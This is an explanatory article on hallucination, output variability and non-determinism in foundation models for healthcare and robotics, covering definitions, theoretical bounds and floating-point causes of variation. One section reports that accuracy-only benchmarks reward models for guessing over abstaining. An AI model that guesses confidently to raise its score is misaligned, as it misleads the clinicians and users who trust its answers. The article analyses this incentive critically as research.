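# Hallucination, non-determinism and output variability in foundation models used in healthcare and robotics

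## What the terms mean and how an output reaches a patient or a robot

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Hospitals use foundation models to draft clinical notes, summarise records and interpret scans, and robotics groups use them to plan and steer robots' movements. Two weaknesses matter in both fields. The models sometimes hallucinate, which means they produce statements that sound right but are false or unsupported. They can also be non-deterministic, giving different outputs for the same input and settings.

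*Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025), a survey of the field, credits Bommasani and colleagues with the name "foundation model". Developers previously trained a separate model on narrower data for each job.

### From probabilities to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole output $s$ of $N$ tokens, given an input $x$, is therefore a product:

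$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(\sigma_i \mid x, \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{i-1})$$

No term in that product measures truth. A likely sentence is often true, because much of the training text is true, but it can be false. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so one wrong word early in a note changes the probabilities for everything after it.

A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. It divides every score $s_i$ by the temperature $T$ before the conversion to probabilities:

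$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is drafting an instruction about a patient's blood thinner after an operation and is choosing between two words, "restart", with a score of 2.0, and "hold" (pause), with a score of 1.5. At temperature 1, the software picks "restart" about 62% of the time and "hold" about 38%. At 0.2, the gap between the scores grows from 0.5 to 2.5, and the split becomes 92% to 8%. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the word with the highest score, here "restart". Engineers call this greedy decoding.

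A real note contains many such choices. If ten of them were independent and each had these odds, the model would pick the favoured word all ten times in only about 45% of runs at temperature 0.2. Changing the temperature adds no information about the patient. The percentages also don't measure how often "restart" is correct, unless the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

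### From images and noise to movements

A vision-language model takes images along with text and produces text. It converts the image into numerical codes, processes them together with the words, and still generates its answer token by token. The answer can therefore describe things that the image does not show. It can even describe an image that nobody supplied, which researchers call a mirage. Such answers lack grounding, which is the dependence of an output on the actual input or on a cited source.

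A vision-language-action model produces robot movements. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, apply the term to a model only if it takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and generates control commands directly. They exclude systems in which a language model only picks from a list of preset skills. This distinction matters for safety because a person or a program can read a list of skills ("go to the table, pick up the cup") before the robot moves, whereas a stream of joint commands is much harder to inspect.

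Some of these models output movements as tokens. The designers divide each dimension of movement into bins, typically 256, and treat each bin as a token. If a hand could travel 25.6 centimetres along one axis, each bin would cover one millimetre. The robot's next movement is then a short sequence of bin numbers, and everything above about scores and temperature also applies to it.

The other main method, which *KerColle* (2026) describes as dominant, is flow matching. It begins with random noise and bends it, step by step, into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, write the process as a differential equation, whose solution is the starting noise plus the sum of many small changes:

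$$a(1) = z + \int_0^1 v\big(a(t);\ t,\ \text{scene},\ \text{instruction}\big)\, dt$$

Here $z$ is the starting noise, which the software draws from a normal distribution, independently of the scene. This noise introduces randomness, as sampling does in text generation. The trained network $v$ uses the camera view and the instruction to compute the direction of change at each moment $t$ from 0 to 1. The end value, $a(1)$, is the action chunk. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) reports that for one fixed observation and one frozen model, different noise gives movements whose errors vary substantially.

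Unlike a one-off text answer, each chunk of actions a robot executes changes what its cameras see next, and the next chunk depends on that view. Yao and colleagues point out that small early differences can accumulate through this loop until one run succeeds and another fails at the same task.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers agree that a hallucination sounds plausible and is wrong in some way. They disagree about which wrong outputs qualify.

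*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines medical hallucination as model output containing misleading medical content that could alter clinical decisions. This definition keeps attention on patients, but whoever labels the errors has to predict how somebody will use the text.

Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, drop that requirement. All five authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration's centre for medical devices, but the paper is a research article, not agency policy. They define a hallucination as a plausible error that may be either impactful or benign. They exclude errors that are obvious and traceable to a known fault of the device. They illustrate the distinction with two CT images. In one, the scanner covered too narrow a range of angles, which caused streaks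 that any radiologist can see. In the other, AI software that sharpens a coarse image has added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features, which a reader can spot only by comparing the image with a full-quality scan. Both errors could harm a patient, but the researchers classify only the second as a hallucination.

Granstedt and colleagues have a good reason to centre their definition on plausibility. Medicine already relies on people to catch a device's mistakes, and people catch the obvious ones. Suppose an older device makes ten serious errors in a thousand scans and readers catch nine, while an AI device makes four and readers catch one. The AI device is more accurate, but three of its errors get through instead of one. The definition's weakness is that plausibility depends on the reader. The same sentence may fool a patient and look absurd to a cardiologist, and Granstedt and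 colleagues leave the threshold for later studies to measure.

Robotics needs a broader definition of hallucination, since a movement is not true or false in the way a sentence is. Chakraborty and colleagues count a plausible-looking output as a hallucination if it breaks a constraint, departs from the desired behaviour or is irrelevant to the task. For a robot planner, a hard constraint might be that each step is physically feasible, and the desired behaviour might be to finish in as few steps as possible. The developer chooses these criteria, so the definition fits almost any deployment.

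This definition may be too broad. A robot that takes a needlessly long route to the right shelf has departed from desired behaviour, but nothing in its plan is false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, would call that a planning error. They reserve "hallucination" for outputs that imply something untrue about the world. Their example is a program that tries to click a "Submit" button on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel".

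These differences change what gets counted, so a published hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which rule the study used. If a summary gives the wrong year for a childhood tonsil operation, Kim and colleagues' test would probably exclude the error, and Granstedt and colleagues would record it as a benign hallucination. Under Chakraborty and colleagues' definition, whether it counts depends on whether the developer made agreement with the record a hard constraint.

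The most workable core definition of hallucination for both fields is a plausible output that is false, or that the input and the evidence do not support, with the harm recorded separately. Granstedt and colleagues themselves give the best argument for recording harm separately, which is that a benign error can become an impactful one when someone later reuses the text for a different decision.

### False, unfaithful or missing

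Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, distinguishes failures of factuality, where an output contradicts the facts, from failures of faithfulness, where it contradicts the input. The two often occur together, but when the input is wrong, an output can have one failure without the other. If a hospital record lists a penicillin allergy that the patient does not have, a summary that repeats it is faithful to the record but factually wrong. Leaving the allergy out would make the summary unfaithful, even though it would be right about the patient. For this reason, Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state what they are treating as the truth, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

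*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) gives a clinical case of contradicting the input. Ten physicians tried a summarising tool on recent patient records. One noticed that the cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as severe, while the summary described it as moderate.

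Other additions contradict nothing. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a study of calls about people with heart attacks, a model wrote down hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. Nobody on the call had stated that diagnosis, but it was a reasonable guess because the doctors had mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis. The raters did not report such inferences as inaccurate, but they labelled them hallucinations because nobody had stated them on the calls. That seems right for a clinical document, since the next reader will assume a doctor reached the conclusion.

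Many papers call a hallucination "intrinsic" if it contradicts the input and "extrinsic" if it does not, but the meaning of "extrinsic" varies. Liu and colleagues, following earlier work on summarisation, use it for statements that the source cannot confirm, whether or not they are true. Cossio uses it for statements that conflict with reality or with the training data. The encephalopathy line is extrinsic by Liu and colleagues' definition but perhaps not by Cossio's.

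An omission, unlike a hallucination, is a relevant fact that was in the input but is missing from the output. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, distinguishes the two by comparing each draft with a reference text. An omission leaves out something in the reference that safe care requires, while a hallucination adds clinical information that the reference neither contains nor implies. Some writers merge them, and *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, lists clinically consequential omission as a type of hallucination. The distinction matters in practice because a reader can question a false statement on the page but needs to know the source to notice a missing one.

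Omissions may also be more common than hallucinations. In Kahl and colleagues' study, physicians left written comments on 147 summaries, and reviewers coded 46 comments as missing information and 5 as hallucination or error. One summary omitted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised. These counts are not error rates, because they include only what busy doctors noticed and chose to write down. The tool also used an old model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could handle only about 8,000 tokens of input and output combined. The reviewers separately coded 27 complaints about such technical limits.

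### Why outputs differ

Output variability covers all differences between outputs that should agree. It has four main sources, and a different person can control each one.

- **Sampling** is the random draw described above, or the random starting noise in a flow-matching robot. Whoever configures the software can switch it off or fix the noise.
- **Numerical effects** remain after that. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services still give varying answers at temperature 0. The main reason, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that the load on the server changes how many requests it processes together. Only the operator of the server can fix this.
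- **Rewording** changes the input without changing its meaning. Granstedt and colleagues cite several studies in which performance varied dramatically with the phrasing of the instructions. A hospital can standardise its prompts, but it cannot standardise how patients talk or how doctors write.
- **Model updates** change the model itself. Retraining that improves one ability can degrade another, and Granstedt and colleagues warn that this drift may be unintentional. A customer can avoid it only if the supplier lets the customer stay on a fixed version.

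Strictly speaking, non-determinism refers only to output variation caused by sampling and numerical effects when the model, input and settings stay the same. In measurement science, repeatability is agreement between runs under identical conditions, and reproducibility is agreement when something changes, such as the prompt, the hardware or the model version. A system can be perfectly repeatable and still give a different answer when a nurse rephrases the question.

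### Two failures that overlap

Variability is not necessarily a symptom of hallucination, and a consistent answer can still be wrong, as the blood-thinner example shows. Here the scores are the same as before, and the surgeon's plan, which is in the model's input, determines which word is correct. The table's rows describe the output from one run, and its columns describe what happens over many runs.

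| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The plan is to restart. At temperature 0 every run gives "restart". | The plan is to restart. At temperature 1 this run gives "restart", but about 38% of runs give "hold". |
| **Wrong** | The plan is to hold. At temperature 0 every run gives "restart". | The plan is to hold. At temperature 1 this run gives "restart", but about 38% of runs give "hold". |

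Hallucinations belong in the bottom row and non-determinism in the right-hand column, so they overlap in the bottom right cell. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) calls answers of that kind confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. The paper separates confabulations from answers that are wrong every time, for instance because the training data contained a common misconception.

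The bottom left cell is the dangerous one for anyone who tests by repetition, because a model that repeats the same error looks reliable. Lowering the temperature makes errors more consistent, which moves them into that cell. When the plan is to hold, the wrong word appears in 62% of runs at temperature 1, 92% at 0.2 and all of them at 0. At 0.2, five runs in a row would all give the wrong word about two times in three.

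Some instability is harmless. "Hold the drug" and "pause the drug" mean the same thing, so a useful measure of variability has to exclude this difference in wording.

### Two paths to harm

In the study of heart-attack transfers, the model's summary sometimes recorded a drug as given when the referring doctor had said only that it was under consideration or ready to give. If the drug is a blood thinner and the summary goes into the record, a doctor at the second hospital could read it, conclude that the patient has had the dose, and not order one.

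People can break this chain at several points. The best chance is for the referring doctor, who was on the call, to review the summary before it enters the record. The same holds for an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Later readers can't check the text against their own memory of the conversation. Granstedt and colleagues observe that a wrongly inserted diagnosis will look plausible to everyone except a doctor who knows the patient's history intimately. The receiving doctor can still telephone or check the log of administered drugs, but would need a reason to doubt the line. An infusion pump with a maximum dose can block an overdose, but it cannot detect a dose within that limit that nobody ordered.

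The second path starts with a robot that is told to wipe a table with a sponge that isn't there. A language model still writes a plan that uses the sponge, because sponges usually appear in text about wiping tables. The robot's arm reaches for the expected spot, and its gripper closes on nothing or on whatever is there instead. Chakraborty and colleagues collect real cases of this sort, including generated robot programs that referred to invalid objects and locations, or told a robot to pick something up when its gripper was already full.

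A program can check a robot's planned action before the robot moves. SayCan, an early planning system that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, multiplies the language model's probability for each available skill by an estimate of the chance that the skill will succeed in the current surroundings. If "pick up the sponge" scores 0.6 for language and 0.1 for feasibility, its product is 0.06, so the system chooses "look for the sponge" over it, which scores 0.3 and 0.9 for a product of 0.27. This check depends on an accurate feasibility estimate. If the vision software has reported a sponge that does not exist, both scores for picking it up will be high. A planner may also abstain by declining to act or asking for help, which prevents the wrong movement but leaves the task undone.

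A person can also approve a written plan, but cannot approve each movement. Some flow-matching models issue up to 50 commands a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds for each. Once the arm is moving, protection has to come from a runtime monitor (a separate check that can stop the system) or from physical measures such as speed and force caps, a fence and an emergency stop button. A force cap limits how hard the gripper can squeeze, whatever caused the mistake, but it doesn't prevent the gripper from closing on a person's hand instead of a sponge.

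## Theory: can hallucination be eliminated?

Checks on a model's output would matter less if developers could build a model that never hallucinated. Theorems from the past few years are sound, but they prove something narrower than the claim people often cite them for, that nobody can build such a model. Whether it is possible depends largely on whether the system is allowed to decline a question.

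### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a program that accepts any text and always finishes with an output. The "ground truth" is another function, $f$, which assigns exactly one correct output to every input. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of $f$ on at least one input, whether or not the wrong output is plausible.

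Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It builds a ground truth that every model on a list gets wrong:

1. List the models. A model changes as it trains, so each stage of each model gets its own number.
2. List the possible inputs. Every text is a finite string of symbols, so a program can number these too.
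3. Give input 0 to model 0, input 1 to model 1 and so on, and record each answer.
4. Define the correct answer to each input as something other than the recorded answer.

Model 7 is then wrong on input 7, and no model on the list is right on every input. Here is the construction for three models and three yes-or-no questions, with the recorded answers in bold.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
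| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Ground truth | no | yes | no |

This ground truth is computable, because a program can run model 7 on input 7 and change the answer. The result is stronger if the correct answer to input 7 must differ from the answers of all models from 0 to 7, and likewise for every other input. Each model then fails on its own input and on every later one, so it fails infinitely often. The list may also contain a single model, so the argument covers any computable model, however its developers built it. Xu and colleagues conclude that no model can eliminate its own hallucinations by reasoning in steps or checking its own work.

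The proof has little to do with medicine, though. It defines the ground truth to contradict the models, and nothing connects that ground truth to drug doses or anatomy. The argument also applies to every other program. For example, some function exists that the dose limiter in an infusion pump fails to compute, but people don't distrust the pump for that reason. Xu and colleagues do offer more natural examples, such as listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet, but few clinical notes require anything similar to this list, which has more than a quadrillion entries at $n = 50$.

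Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and strengthen it by showing that a single ground truth can make all computable models hallucinate. They object that infinitely many failures can still be rare. Suppose inputs 0, 1 and 2 occur with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and so on. A model that fails on input 20 and everything after it has infinitely many failures, but a user would meet one about once in a million tries. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can push the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The proof assumes a suitable training method, so it does not guarantee this for the models hospitals buy. But it does mean that when a real model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or algorithms,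 not the limit established by the diagonal argument.

### Facts that appear only once

A statistical argument comes closer to what real models do. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts that can't be worked out from a rule, such as what a named stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. Some of these facts will be missing from any training set. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next fact will be new as roughly the share of facts in the data so far that appeared exactly once. If half of the lunch reports in a collection appear once, about half of the next batch will be new.

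The argument also requires the model to be calibrated, which here means that statements it generates with a given probability must, on average, be equally common in real text. This sense of calibration concerns how often statements occur, not how often answers are right. A calibrated model has to produce lunch reports that are not in its training data about as often as real writers do. It has no information about which of these reports are true, and far more false reports are possible than true ones, so nearly all of them will be false. The hallucination rate is therefore at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, even if that data contains no errors.

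That bound depends on assumptions about how evenly truth and probability are spread over the unseen statements. *Innovation* (2026), which extends this work with new lower bounds, points out that without one of these assumptions, the error term grows with the training corpus until the bound no longer rules out a hallucination rate of zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive the same result from a more general link between generating statements and classifying them. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. Any language model can take the test as a classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability, and otherwise rejects it. Then

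$$\text{generation error} \ \ge\ 2 \times \text{classification error} \ -\ \frac{|V|}{|E|} \ -\ \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

The factor of 2 arises because half of the test is random errors. Suppose the classifier's only mistake is to reject valid statements that account for 20% of real text, because the model gave each of them too little probability. These statements make up 10% of the test, so the classification error is 10%. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must still consist of statements with probabilities this low. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones, almost all of that 20% will be false, which makes the generation error about 20%.

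For arbitrary facts the classifier can do no better than chance on anything absent from the training data, which brings back the facts that appear once. Kalai and colleagues call their share the singleton rate, $s$, and extend the earlier theorem to cover prompts and answers of "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{generation error} \ \ge\ s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

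Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, $N$ is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the error rate is at least 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, which makes the bound negative and therefore uninformative. In a 2026 follow-up, the same researchers say that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship between singletons and hallucination.

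This theory also connects hallucination with output variability. A model with no evidence for any particular date spreads its probability over many dates, so repeated runs produce different answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The singleton argument gives no reason for a model to get facts wrong when they appear many times in the training data, such as the usual adult dose of a common painkiller. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned repeatedly, yet models became notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues attribute some of the errors that the singleton argument does not explain to poor models. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", because it handles text in multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1,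 which spells the word out first, reliably gives the correct answer, one. Other errors come from false statements in the training data or from questions unlike anything in it.

The singleton argument is weakest where the model works from a document, as AI scribes and record summarisers do. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur, since a program that could check the output against the source could filter them out. In the previous section's example, a summary downgraded a patient's aortic stenosis from severe to moderate even though the correct word was in the cardiology note, so missing facts do not explain the error.

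### Why further training leaves the guessing in place

The calibration argument applies to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further to be helpful and accurate, which can reduce hallucination but also make the model less well calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this further training and less so afterwards. The calibration argument alone therefore doesn't explain why finished models still hallucinate.

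Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the tests developers use to evaluate their models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while abstaining scores 0, so a model can expect a higher score from guessing however unsure it is.

They propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

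$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.) The 10% guess now scores −2.6 on average.

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | 1 point ($t=0.5$) | 3 points ($t=0.75$) | 9 points ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
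| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure of a drug interaction should therefore answer if the penalty for an error is 3 points and abstain if it is 9. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for general tests, because harm depends on the application and the user. A hospital testing a model for one task could more easily set a suitable penalty.

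Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit. They illustrate the effect on rankings with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini ranks below o4-mini on accuracy, but it would rank above it if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one. The scores per hundred questions would then be about −5 for GPT-5-mini and −56 for o4-mini.

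In February 2026 the same researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on these questions, with and without a safeguard that made the model abstain if two of its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty for errors, the models scored higher with the safeguard than without it. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, which is the score a model would get by always abstaining.

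The experiment is good evidence that grading affects which version of a model looks best, and developers choose between versions by their scores. It is weaker evidence that grading is why hallucination persists. A direct test would be to train similar models under both kinds of grading and compare how often they hallucinate.

### Whether the system has to answer

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system could look up answers in a fixed database, use a calculator for sums and reply "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the system never hallucinates. The diagonal argument still applies, because some ground truth exists that the system fails to reproduce, but it fails by declining to answer, not by asserting something false. Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates, but their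 conclusion is about models that must eventually answer some question outside their training data.

Avoiding hallucination this way makes a system less useful. A hospital could easily build a lookup system for a hundred common doses, but people want foundation models for the questions that nobody listed in advance. For those questions, a developer has to balance the risk of wrong answers against leaving questions unanswered.

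Cossio, following Xu and colleagues, takes the inevitability theorems to mean that language models cannot make safety-critical decisions without outside aids such as knowledge bases or human control. That may well be good advice, but the diagonal argument doesn't support it, for the same reason that it doesn't rule out using infusion pumps. The case for supervision has to rest on how often models err and how much harm those errors cause.

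None of the theorems gives those figures for a particular clinic or robot. The diagonal argument contains no probabilities. To use the singleton bound, a hospital would need to know how many relevant facts appear exactly once in the supplier's training data, and the resulting bound would apply to the base model, not the finished product.

### Images and movements

The proofs were written with text in mind, but a computer also stores a scan or a motor command as a string of numbers. The diagonal argument therefore extends to any program that interprets images or moves a robot, though it is as uninformative there as it is for text. Xu and colleagues also assume that each input has a single correct output, which suits robots badly because an arm can reach a cup by many paths. Suzuki and colleagues allow a set of acceptable outputs for each input, and their negative result still holds. But they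 consider only deterministic models, so their theorems don't cover differences between runs.

The link between generating and classifying applies to images more easily than the singleton argument does. The 2025 theorem allows for a prompt, which could include a scan, and Kalai and colleagues note in 2026 that tokens can represent images. A model that cannot tell a valid radiology report from an invalid one should therefore be expected to write invalid ones. But the evidence for a fracture is in the scan, so a fracture is not an arbitrary fact like a birthday. If a model misses a fracture or invents one, the theory suggests the cause is a poor model or unfamiliar input, and better training might fix either.

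The term $|V|/|E|$ can make the bound uninformative for robot movements. It is tiny for birthdays, where wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. But a robot reaching across an empty table may have as many acceptable movements as unacceptable ones, which makes the ratio 1, and the bound then gives no information about the error rate. Flow-matching models are also not trained on next-token prediction, so the argument that training produces calibration does not directly apply to them.

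A sponge's position on a particular table this morning resembles an arbitrary fact, since no training set contains it. But a robot with a camera can look for the sponge before reaching for it.

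## Numerical experiments: why identical inputs give different outputs

Most commercial services can return different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest score. This happens because rounding makes the scores vary slightly from run to run. The variation changes which token is picked only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but a long output can contain many such near-ties, and one changed token can alter everything after it.

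### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Every addition rounds its result to fit, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, 0.1 is so small relative to $10^{20}$ that rounding removes it before the subtraction. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

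Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which take half the memory of 32-bit formats but round more coarsely. In BF16, a widely used 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result. A model computes long sums throughout its calculation, so these small differences can reach the final scores.

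### How other people's requests change the sum

A language model server that processed exactly the same batch of requests again would return exactly the same answers. Many engineers attribute varying outputs to graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of calculations at once and could add up the results in an unpredictable order, as each one finishes. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. Some GPU programs do add numbers in order of arrival, but those that compute a language model's output almost never need to.

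Identical requests can give different outputs because the server processes them in batches of different sizes. A server handles several users' requests together to save time, and the number in each batch depends on how busy it is. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute complete sums for its own share of the requests. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so a kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The number of other users' requests therefore affects the result, even though their text never enters the calculation. Ordinary processors and Google's AI chips have the same problem.

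The passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes as an example of the mistaken explanation also appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper, but their experiments don't depend on that explanation. They deliberately varied the batch size, number of GPUs and GPU type, all of which can change the order of addition without any race between calculations.

### From a rounding error to a different text

In the earlier blood-thinner example, "restart" scored 2.0 and "hold" scored 1.5, a lead of 0.5. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such leads shift when a model moves from one type of Nvidia GPU to another. In BF16, the median shift was about 0.06. A shift of that size would not normally reverse a lead of 0.5, but it might reverse a lead of 0.03. Across 2.6 million tokens, the lead was less than 0.1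 about 1% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two runs produced the same text up to a certain word. In one run, the model then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked a different word.

The longer the output, the more likely rounding is to change at least one token. If each token had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 100-token message would change in about 10% of runs and a 1,000-token note in about 63%. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server handling six new requests a second. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most differed again almost immediately.

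Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The test shows that wording can vary even at temperature zero, but it did not measure how many of the 80 answers contained errors.

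### How often the change matters

Yuan and colleagues tested how often four models correctly solved mathematics and programming problems. Each model had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). For greedy decoding, they ran each model in all 12 combinations of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes.

The study's figures of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length are standard deviations across the 12 settings, though people often quote them as differences between settings. The largest deviation in accuracy came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, on a mathematics competition called AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so a deviation of 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a test with 500 problems, the same model varied by about 1 point. The table gives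 the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points. FP16 is another 16-bit format, with finer rounding than BF16.

| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME (30 problems) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

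In BF16, the length of the reasoning model's answers to a given AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning.

Switching to 32-bit arithmetic removed most of the variation. In BF16, the reasoning model's text differed between settings on all 30 AIME problems, and in 32-bit it differed on none. But 32-bit arithmetic only makes flips rarer, and the same model's text still differed on 24% of the hardest programming problems. Yuan and colleagues also report that 32-bit arithmetic doubles memory use and running time.

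Changing the numerical format can alter a model's answers even when the hardware and the batch stay the same. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16. Repeated runs in the same format matched exactly, but 49% to 100% of outputs differed between the formats, depending on the model and the test. This could affect a hospital without the hospital knowing, because an operator may run copies of one model in different formats on different servers.

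Answers with different text can still produce the same result. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, was given a set of programming tasks, only 26% of its answers were identical in the two formats, but the programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 98% of tasks. On school mathematics problems, however, 19% of the model's final answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. How much a change in the text matters depends on the task, and these figures can't be applied to clinical notes.

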